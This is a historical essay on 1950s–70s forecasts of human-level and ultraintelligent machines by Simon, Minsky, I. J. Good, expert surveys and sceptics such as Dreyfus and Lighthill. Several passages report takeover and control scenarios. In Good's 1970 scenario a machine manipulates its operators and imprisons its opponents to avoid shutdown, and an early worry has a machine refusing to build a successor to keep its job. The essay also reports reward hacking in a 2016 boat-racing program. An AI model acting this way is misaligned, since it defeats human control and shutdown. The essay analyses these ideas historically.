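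By 1967 most psychologists were not simulating thinking on computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was as sympathetic to the idea as any place and had its own computer, but in an average week in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours the machine was in use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the centre was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Simon had trouble even at his own university. He, Newell and a colleague had federal money for computer simulation from about 1961, but he recalled that most of the younger psychologists they tried to recruit "did not become believers" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

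Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists adopt a tool as a theory only once they use it every day. Psychologists could not see the mind as a computer while computers were rare, unreliable and run by operators. Personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and the idea that thinking is computation spread quickly after that. Simon found this explanation of why the idea took so long to spread convincing.

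The prediction came true for one branch of psychology. By the 1980s, most theories of memory and problem solving were qualitative statements about information-processing systems. For example, the theory that people hold a few items in a small short-term store and move some of them to a larger long-term one is such a statement, even if nobody writes the program. But psychologists also study personality, social life and mental illness, and most of their theories about these have nothing to do with programs. The claim about "most theories in psychology" was therefore too strong, and probably still is.

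### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most famous forecast in a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, which may be why some writers move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, gives the deadline as 1985.

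Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like a human-level machine, because in the next sentence Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as service work and driving earth-movers over rough ground. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, and people might keep some jobs for the same reason even if machines could do everything. Simon's expectation about jobs therefore does not weaken his technical claim.

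The claim was false in 1980 and 1985, and it is still false in 2026, since no robot can do the range of manual jobs that an ordinary builder or nurse does. The rest of the essay has aged better. Langlois thinks, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), that the essay's predictions about which tasks people would keep doing have held up remarkably well.

### What Minsky said

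In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. His forecast was more careful than his reputation suggests. When he died in 2016, no machine had come close.

Muehlhauser quotes Minsky in 1967 as "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Few people in the 1990s would have said that this had happened. In 2026 someone could reasonably argue that the part about compartments of intellect has come true, but that is another generation later. American Heritage quotes Minsky in 1982 calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

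The boldest quotation is from Minsky, in Darrach's 1970 *Life* article. He predicts that "in from three to eight years" a machine will have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach reported that many of the other researchers he consulted thought this somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years instead.

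There are good reasons to doubt that Minsky said it. Muehlhauser found two histories of the field that report he denied it soon after publication, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". He claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's joking estimate that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

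Darrach was also an unreliable reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about. His opening scene has Shakey rolling down a corridor at four miles an hour, looking into each room until it finds the right one. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers the whole time he was there.

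The forecast of three to eight years also fits badly with the one Minsky had published three years earlier, which allowed a generation. It seems fairer to judge him by that 1967 forecast, which he certainly wrote and which also did not come true in time.

### Simon's defence

Simon never took the four predictions back. In 1983 he told an audience that a system that can process symbols can think if programmed appropriately, and that people should test it as they would a person, by giving it a problem to solve (Creative Computing, 1983). According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, he admitted after Deep Blue's victory that he had been wrong about chess by a factor of four.

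In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In his reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons.

Simon's defence is reasonable if the question is what computers would eventually do. He was right that a machine could beat the world chess champion and find a proof that had escaped Tarski, when plenty of educated people in 1957 would have said that neither could ever happen. But his audience planned operations for a living, and anyone who had used the talk to plan for 1967 would have been about thirty years early.

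The factor of four also fits the Robbins proof, which came 39 years after the talk. Multiplying the twenty years in the 1960 claim by four moves its date to 2040. But there is no particular reason why a factor based on chess and an algebra problem should apply to every job that people do.

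## Why did I. J. Good expect an ultraintelligent machine, and by when?

Simon and Minsky expected machines to match people, but Good expected one to far surpass people, because a machine that is good at designing machines could design its own successor. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was more likely than not to happen before the end of the century.

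### A codebreaker who gave odds

Irving John Good (1916–2009) grew up in London and took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. He then joined Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German military messages. He was the main statistician in Turing's team and later worked in Newman's. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, lists him among seven people who helped to design the second version of Colossus, an electronic codebreaking computer, in 1943. After the war he taught briefly at Manchester, made a few suggestions for its computer and went back to secret government work. He moved to a university in Virginia in 1967.

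Good was a Bayesian statistician, so he treated a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence came in. This probably explains why he often gave odds where Simon made flat predictions. He also enjoyed unfinished ideas. He edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas, which included his own 1962 essay on artificial intelligence.

### From a book review to an explosion

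In the 1960s, when Good wrote about a coming intelligence explosion, he cited his 1951 review of a book by the physicist Hartree. Also in 1951, Hartree told BBC listeners that computers follow their instructions blindly. Turing gave his talk about machines outstripping "our feeble powers" at about the same time. Good and Turing had discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, so it is hard to say which of them had the idea first.

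Von Neumann had also come close to this idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes a lecture of December 1949 in which he said that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that level, he thought, the process could become "explosive", with each machine building a more complex one. But he was discussing machines that reproduce, and did not say they would be intelligent.

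Good gave his first full account in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about Rosenblatt's perceptron. Good was not very impressed by the mathematics, since Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. But he thought the approach worth pursuing alongside ordinary programming.

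Near the end of the lecture, Good imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. At that point, he said, an explosion would "clearly occur", and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and stop working. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing in his view was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

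Good also expected the change to be quick. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was close to some critical size, so people would go from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones in a short time. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he hoped would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

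In his 1962 essay, Good described a route to the machine. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that our ancestors were human for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby machine. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

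The argument for the step to the lizard measures difficulty by how long evolution took. This measure is shaky because evolution was not directed at intelligence, and a step that evolved quickly could still be hard for engineers. The step from an ordinary baby to Newton is more convincing. Their brains were presumably about the same size and similarly built, so whatever made the difference probably was not hard to produce.

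### The argument of 1965

The version that people usually quote comes from Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He published this monograph in 1965 but had finished the first draft in April 1963. The argument takes up one paragraph, which amounts to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
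2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

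The first step is a definition, so the only question is whether anything could meet it. Many people thought nothing could. According to Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, Good answered them in a 1965 *New Scientist* article, arguing that human intelligence has limits and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it.

One objection to the idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that a mind cannot be a machine. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, but the machine can never prove it. In *Human and Machine Logic*, a paper from the 1960s, Good noted that the person will believe the statement if he believes that the system is consistent.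 But nobody could easily check the consistency of a program complicated enough to be intelligent. And a machine that could not prove the statement could still be much better than people at designing machines.

Good's definition is stricter than necessary for his argument. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it was bad at poetry or politics. So if the argument is right, the explosion could begin before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. In the 1958 lecture, he required only a machine that was "good enough".

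The third step is less secure than it looks, because Good compared his machine with any one person, and no one person was going to build it. Suppose a thousand engineers spend ten years designing it. A machine far better than each of them might still be worse than all of them working together, in which case it could not improve the design any faster than they could. Good gave part of an answer in 1962, when he pointed out that human committees have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech". Machines could link up so closely that several would act as one. But this requires several machines, and Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive.

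Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had once sold computers for Ferranti. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure. If the extra money only bought a faster machine, Vinge's doubts about speed would apply.

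Another worry was that a machine might refuse to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, as in a science fiction story Good had read. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This might not reassure a machine that cared about its own survival, since it might not be the same machine after such a change.

### Would the improvements keep coming?

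The fourth step depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Each machine could be better than the last without intelligence ever growing very much. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the original machine's ability, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the machine's ability never reaches double the original's.

A simple formula shows how much the pace matters. Let *I* be a machine's ability at design, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to *I* raised to some power *r*:

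d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*r*

Suppose also that the first doubling takes two years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes two years, and after twenty years the machine is about a thousand times as able. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and after twenty years the machine is only 26 times as able. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (two years, one year, six months and so on), and ability becomes infinite after four years.

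Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last case must break down at some point, but growth could go a long way first. Solomonoff (1985) modeled this kind of runaway growth in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. According to a later summary, the model's curve reaches infinity in 11 years, with computing power per dollar doubling every four years.

Good gave no formula and no reason to expect one value of *r* over another, so "unquestionably" was too strong. But his standard for an explosion was fairly modest. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before, so even a 26-fold gain in twenty years might have qualified.

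Good also considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. In that case, machines would be "fantastically useful" for finding information and would translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The hope of an intelligence explosion would then rest on specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that there is no ceiling.

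Good considered what might put a ceiling on intelligence. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons, natural or artificial, might become impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, and why genius is supposed to be close to madness. Good preferred other explanations. The neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and the head about as large as it can be without making us top-heavy. A machine does not have to balance its brain on a body, so if he was right, we can infer little about the limits on machines from the limits on human brains.

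Two colleagues raised other difficulties. R. A. Fairthorne warned Good privately that experiments on small artificial networks could be very misleading about large ones, because engineers often find that things behave differently at full scale. An editor of the anthology added a note to the end of Good's essay saying that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, probably persuaded few readers. But the point also applies to ordinary science, since a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to get better, however clever its designer is.

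The same is at least partly true of machine design. Good expected people to find the right design for the first machine by successive approximation, alternating between theory and experiment. Its successors might need fewer experiments, but someone or something would still have to build and test each new machine. This is probably the best reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would be very fast, although it doesn't rule one out.

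### What sort of machine?

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at the same time. By the count he used in 1965, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and they work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but he doubted that this would make up the difference. So he imagined a vast network of artificial neurons with an ordinary computer attached for the more routine calculations. Each artificial neuron might have a tiny radio. Two neurons would be connected if their radios were tuned to about the same frequency, and learning would improve the tuning.

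Good was not sure of this. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may spend much of its effort compensating, so a machine with reliable parts might need less parallel processing. He also did not think that the number of neurons alone determined intelligence. He noted that whales have about three times as many as humans, though he added that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

Good wanted a parallel machine mainly because of memory. He reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. The hard part is recalling the right one at the right moment. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, each with its own strength of association. A machine that worked through lists of these pairs one step at a time would be slow, whereas people recall associations without noticing.

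Good explained human recall with what he called the subassembly theory. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons, a "cell assembly". Hebb's student P. M. Milner modified this so that assemblies inhibit one another. Good assumed that an assembly is active for up to half a second, during which it keeps the rest of the cortex mostly quiet. In his theory, when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller groups of neurons within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies help determine which assembly becomes active next, so a thought depends on the last several thoughts, not just the latest. For example, a person reciting pi cannot work out the next digit from the current one alone, because each digit is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice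 in the part he has learned, the subassemblies left active by the last six digits are enough to determine the next. On this theory, the meaning a statement has for someone is the set of subassemblies that it leaves active.

This made meaning a practical matter for the designer. If each idea could be worded in a hundred ways, a machine that stored the wordings would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas, one for each pair of wordings, while a machine that stored the meanings would need one. Good thought that a neural network could learn to store meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. The radios were not adopted, but large neural networks on highly parallel hardware turned out to be a very good guess.

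### 1978, or the end of the century

Good made his first estimate in the IBM lecture, guessing that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. Counting from December 1958, that means between 1972 and 1988, with a central estimate of the end of 1978.

Good's reasons were mostly general. The number of neurons in the brain counted against an early date, but he expected that within ten years there would be small, cheap electronic parts perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought that engineers could improve on evolution, which is "extremely wasteful and blind", and that programs had already had limited success. None of these reasons supports an estimate of twenty years over ten or fifty.

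The 1962 essay also gives 1978, "for what it is worth". This was presumably the same estimate, but Good now applied it to much more than a useful brain. His "all this" included the explosion in science and possibly a world government.

In the 1965 monograph he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This looks up to 22 years later than his 1958 estimate, but part of the difference may be in wording. The 1958 estimate was conditional on people building the machine within a hundred years, which he also called "odds on". If he meant a 60 per cent chance, the chance of a machine was about 30 per cent by 1978 and perhaps 50 to 60 per cent by 2000. So he could have held the same opinion in 1958 and 1965.

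One passage in the monograph suggests that Good had given up on 1978. He expected very large sums to be hard to raise before the machine was built, but he thought that the achievements of people and computers working in close partnership "by say 1980" were likely to bring in large grants. A machine that depended on those grants could hardly be built by 1978. He was also too optimistic about hardware. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million.

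In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected the machine "within a few decades". He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and used the history of the earlier ones to predict the rest. Some readers infer a date of 1993 or 1994 from the paper, which would fit both "a few decades" and the earlier claim about the twentieth century. That would be 23 or 24 years after the paper, slightly longer than the twenty years forecast in 1958.

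### Who controls the machine?

People who quote the fifth step of the 1965 argument often leave out its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good seems to have assumed that people would not work out how to control it themselves. But a machine that was not already docile would have no reason to give honest advice, so we could only trust the advice if we had mostly solved the problem before asking. The condition would also have to hold for the machine's successors, which people would understand even less.

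In 1962, Good thought that sooner or later there should be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed that they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into a single machine, though he did not explain why they would want to.

By 1970 Good was more worried. lukeprog quotes his reply to people who said we could always switch off the power. Good argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motives, as they should with politicians. He proposed an association to discuss the dangers and hoped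 people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

He also asked in that paper how bad it would be if machines took over and people died out. He thought that if machines cannot be conscious, there would be only a "zombie world" of complicated activity that nobody experienced. He gave this a value of zero and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, whose value he thought was negative. This comparison leaves out any good lives people would otherwise have had.

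In 1982 Good was still thinking along the lines of the 1965 condition. He doubted that philosophers, who had been trying for 2,500 years, would settle what an ethical machine should do in time for anyone to build one. He therefore did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

The monograph begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good seems to have changed his mind about this in old age. The evidence comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. When Good received the IEEE's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person, but it was not read out at the ceremony. After his death, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton,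 gave Barrat a copy.

In the passage Barrat quotes, Good says he wrote the sentence during the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat is the only source for this, and he was writing a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence. But he quotes Good at some length, and the quotations fit with what Good had published. Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958, in the same lecture in which he discussed the intelligence explosion. His view of the rivalry between countries had changed, however. In 1962 he had expected the machines to settle it among themselves.

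## What did surveys and sceptics of the time expect?

The famous forecasts were somewhat earlier than most computer scientists would have given. In a 1972 poll, about a third of the computer scientists surveyed expected a machine with adult human intelligence in twenty years, and another third expected one in fifty. The best-known sceptics mostly argued that the early programs were poor evidence for what would come next, and rarely argued about dates.

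### Licklider's fifteen years

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a group planning research for the US Air Force, which estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. He wanted scientists and officers to work with computers directly and get answers at once, instead of handing over a job and waiting. Developing this partnership would hardly be worthwhile if machines could soon do the thinking alone. Licklider allowed five years to develop it and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

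Taken literally, Licklider's estimate puts the thinking machine somewhere between 1975 and 2465, but his plan didn't depend on a more precise date. He had kept a record of his own work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. A computer could do much of that without being intelligent, so a partnership between people and computers made sense even if it lasted only ten years. Licklider also had more money to spend than the other forecasters. From 1962 he ran the Defense Department office that paid for much American research on artificial intelligence, including Minsky's.

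### Eighty-two experts

At RAND, Gordon and Helmer tried to get dates from a larger group for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half were RAND staff or consultants. Most were engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians or economists, and the few writers included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

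Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and never meet. After each round the organisers tell everyone how the answers were spread and why some people disagreed, and the experts can then revise their answers. This is meant to stop people from deferring to the most persuasive speaker or defending an opinion because they have already given it in public. Gordon and Helmer ran six panels on different subjects through four rounds, about two months apart, and got around fifteen replies per panel in each round. For most developments they worked out the year by which each expert saw an even chance of the development happening, and reported the median.

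One item for the automation panel was first worded as computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The organisers decided this was too vague, so in the third round they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, which fewer than one person in two thousand can do. The median answer was 1995, with a quarter of the answers before 1985 and a quarter after 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" only meant responding to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000.

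The panel agreed unusually closely, but on a much smaller claim than the one it started with. Across the whole study, when the median answer was 26 years away, the middle half of the answers typically ranged from about 17 to 43 years away, which here would have meant 1981 to 2007.

The smaller claim has arguably come true. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. That is a generous reading, because he left out the picture puzzles and ChatGPT's training data may have included similar questions. On that reading, the panel's median forecast was 33 years too early. The panels' combined forecasts also included a permanent moon base by 1984 and a universal language by 2000, neither of which happened.

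Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that people kept joining and leaving the panels, that many questions were ambiguous, and that the organisers had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons. One respondent said he would rather have one expert's opinion than the same opinion diluted by "a multitude of incompetent guessers". The breakdown of respondents by profession has no category for computer scientists.

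### Michie's poll

In 1972 Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley Park with Turing and Good, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. He reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* in *Nature* (Michie, 1973). According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

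Counted from 1972, those answers mean 1992, 2022 and later. The bands were crude, since someone who expected the machine in 30 years had to round to 20 or 50. Even so, the middle respondent expected it decades later than Simon, who had said 1980, and about twenty years later than Good, who thought it more likely than not by 2000. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It fell well short of an adult in some ways but came much closer than anything available in 1992.

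Michie asked about the date of significant industrial benefits separately from the date of human-level machines. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents still expected success in the field to enrich human intellectual and cultural life. A respondent could expect this and also see a substantial risk of takeover, if he thought enrichment was the more likely outcome.

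Some experts would not name a date. McCarthy thought programs could probably be made more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody could say how long it would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made.

In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the dangers. They worried that city dwellers would come to depend for electricity, banking and policing on computer networks that nobody fully understood or controlled. Their suggested remedies included auditing programs and researching programs that could understand other programs. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that the participants put off acting until the technology was further along. It also argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous, partly because they feared for their funding.

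### What *Fortune* told its readers

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) had given businessmen reading *Fortune* a more reassuring account, though it reported the optimists' views at length. Newell and Simon expected a program that could do practically everything a brain does, and Simon stood by his 1957 predictions, which had three years left to run. Minsky thought that in thirty years, by 1994, computers would in many ways be smarter than people. He said a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, but "if we loaf, we may never have it".

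Burck sided with the doubters. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said that human thought grows with the person, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, and that no existing or proposed program had these features. He feared that people would hand moral and political decisions to machines that pursued one goal too narrowly. Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

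Burck also repeated an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, but the arithmetic is wrong. He gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. The total is less than half the cost of the Apollo programme and about a hundred-millionth of the figure he printed. Nobody could have built such a copy at those prices or known how to wire it, but readers got the impression that cost alone made it impossible.

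### Samuel against Wiener

Samuel told Burck that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees, and that programs would eventually tell machines how to design and build more powerful ones. The second prediction is the premise of Good's argument, but Samuel drew the opposite conclusion, that people would stay on top. They would first have to show the machine how to do it, which would require them to understand even more themselves.

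He had already made this case in *Science* in 1960, in reply to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Wiener claimed that machines can go beyond the limits of their designers, and cited Samuel's own program among his examples. Wiener thought that a fast machine might do its damage before anyone could step in, and that it might pursue the goal it was given instead of the one people wanted. For instance, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but leave the country destroyed.

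Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or derived from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules.

The part about intentions that follow by rules supports most of Wiener's argument. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it kept doing this, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The program had no will of its own, but it did exactly what the researchers had rewarded instead of what they wanted.

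Turing's guess that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the pupil has been closer to the truth than Samuel's claim that people must understand more than the machine. Samuel did allow an exception for large networks with unknown internal connections, which he thought would be unpredictable and so potentially dangerous. But he thought the networks of 1960 were closer to a flatworm than to a human being. If practical large networks ever arrived, he wrote, people would need to look at the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had.

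### The first step

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. By 1960 he had decided that good, fully automatic translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program could not work this out from a dictionary. It would need an encyclopaedia of ordinary facts, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving it one was absurd.

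He also complained that people who get a machine to do something badly tend to assume they are a good part of the way to doing it well, a criticism that critics of artificial intelligence still repeat. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 per cent of translation to take many times as much effort as the first 80. John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge, two researchers whom Burck quotes, had a similar worry about their whole field. They compared themselves to pioneers who had tested their axes on twigs and might find that the trees were several miles thick.

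A US government committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped. Michie later called the subject "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". He agreed with Bar-Hillel that machine translation would need an encyclopaedia, but thought people could build one. To show how much it would have to contain, he quoted two sentences from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that could hold a dialogue in English. In both, councilmen refuse some women a demonstration permit, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". Anyone translating them into French has to know who "they" are, because French has different words for male and female "they".

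Bar-Hillel was right that good machine translation would be difficult, but wrong that it was impossible. The experts in Gordon and Helmer's study had expected automatic translating machines by 1984, and good ones took about thirty years longer. Nobody wrote the encyclopaedia he thought a machine would need, but language models learned enough of that knowledge from text. By 2019, one could choose the right reading in about 90 per cent of a standard set of sentences like Winograd's.

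His general complaint still holds, because he argued only that you can't judge the length of the journey from the first step, not that the rest of it is long.

### Dreyfus and the ten-year-old

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He observed that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each begun with quick success and then stalled. He thought this was because people do not think by searching through possibilities. A good chess player has a vague awareness of the whole board, which draws his attention to a weak spot before he starts counting out moves. People can also tell what matters in a problem and use context to cope with an ambiguous remark. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could reduce these abilities to rules. He compared the researchers to alchemists, whose early successes with other substances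 encouraged them to keep trying to make gold.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied to Dreyfus with a long memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, but the reply people remember is a chess game. Dreyfus had mentioned a program that lost to a ten-year-old, and in 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him. The loss showed only that he was not very good at chess, and he protested that he had just been reporting how programs played at the time. Deep Blue is better evidence against him. It had nothing like a vague awareness of the board, and it beat the world champion by the kind of counting out that Dreyfus thought insufficient.

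Dreyfus was largely right about common sense. Programs built from hand-written rules kept failing at it, and the systems that made progress were neural networks, which do not store knowledge as explicit rules. He became more sympathetic to neural networks in the 1980s. But they run on ordinary digital computers, and in 1965 he had suspected that intelligence might need a different kind of device.

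### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The most damaging sceptic was an outsider, Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) approved, with reservations, of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but saw little point in the general work on robots that was supposed to connect them. He was also scathing about forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he thought the field's record gave no reason to believe them.

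His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps and a hundred billion billion ways to take twenty. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones.

Michie and McCarthy argued with Lighthill in a televised BBC debate in June 1973. McCarthy replied that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion, and that intelligence was a subject in its own right, not a bridge between two others. In *Nature* that February, Michie had called the explosion the field's "natural enemy" and given examples of how knowledge could overcome it. One was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For a compound with 11,428,365 possible structures, DENDRAL used one kind of measurement and some stored chemical knowledge to cut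 the number to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one.

Michie also described a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed. There are too many arrangements to try one by one. But opposite corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. A person had to notice this, just as chemists had to supply DENDRAL with its chemistry, and Michie admitted that no program could yet come up with such an insight. His examples therefore answered Lighthill only for problems where people had already supplied the insight.

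Lighthill was right to doubt the forecasts he quoted, none of which came true on time, but his advice looks worse. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, blamed him for a "shotgun divorce" between the people who studied minds and the people who built useful programs, and for the "AI winter" that followed in Britain. Some of the best later ideas came from contact between those two groups. For example, the design of image-recognition networks was partly based on experiments on how cats see.

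Michie cared about robots because he thought ordinary errands were hard to program. He pointed out that the Apollo computer could get a spacecraft to the moon and back because a few equations describe everything that matters on the way. Going to the tobacconist and back was much harder, he thought, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and nobody can write a routine for every such surprise. The Apollo computer did its job in 1969, but a robot that went out for tobacco on its own would still be unusual in 2026.

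## How did Good put a price on the machine, and does his method hold up?

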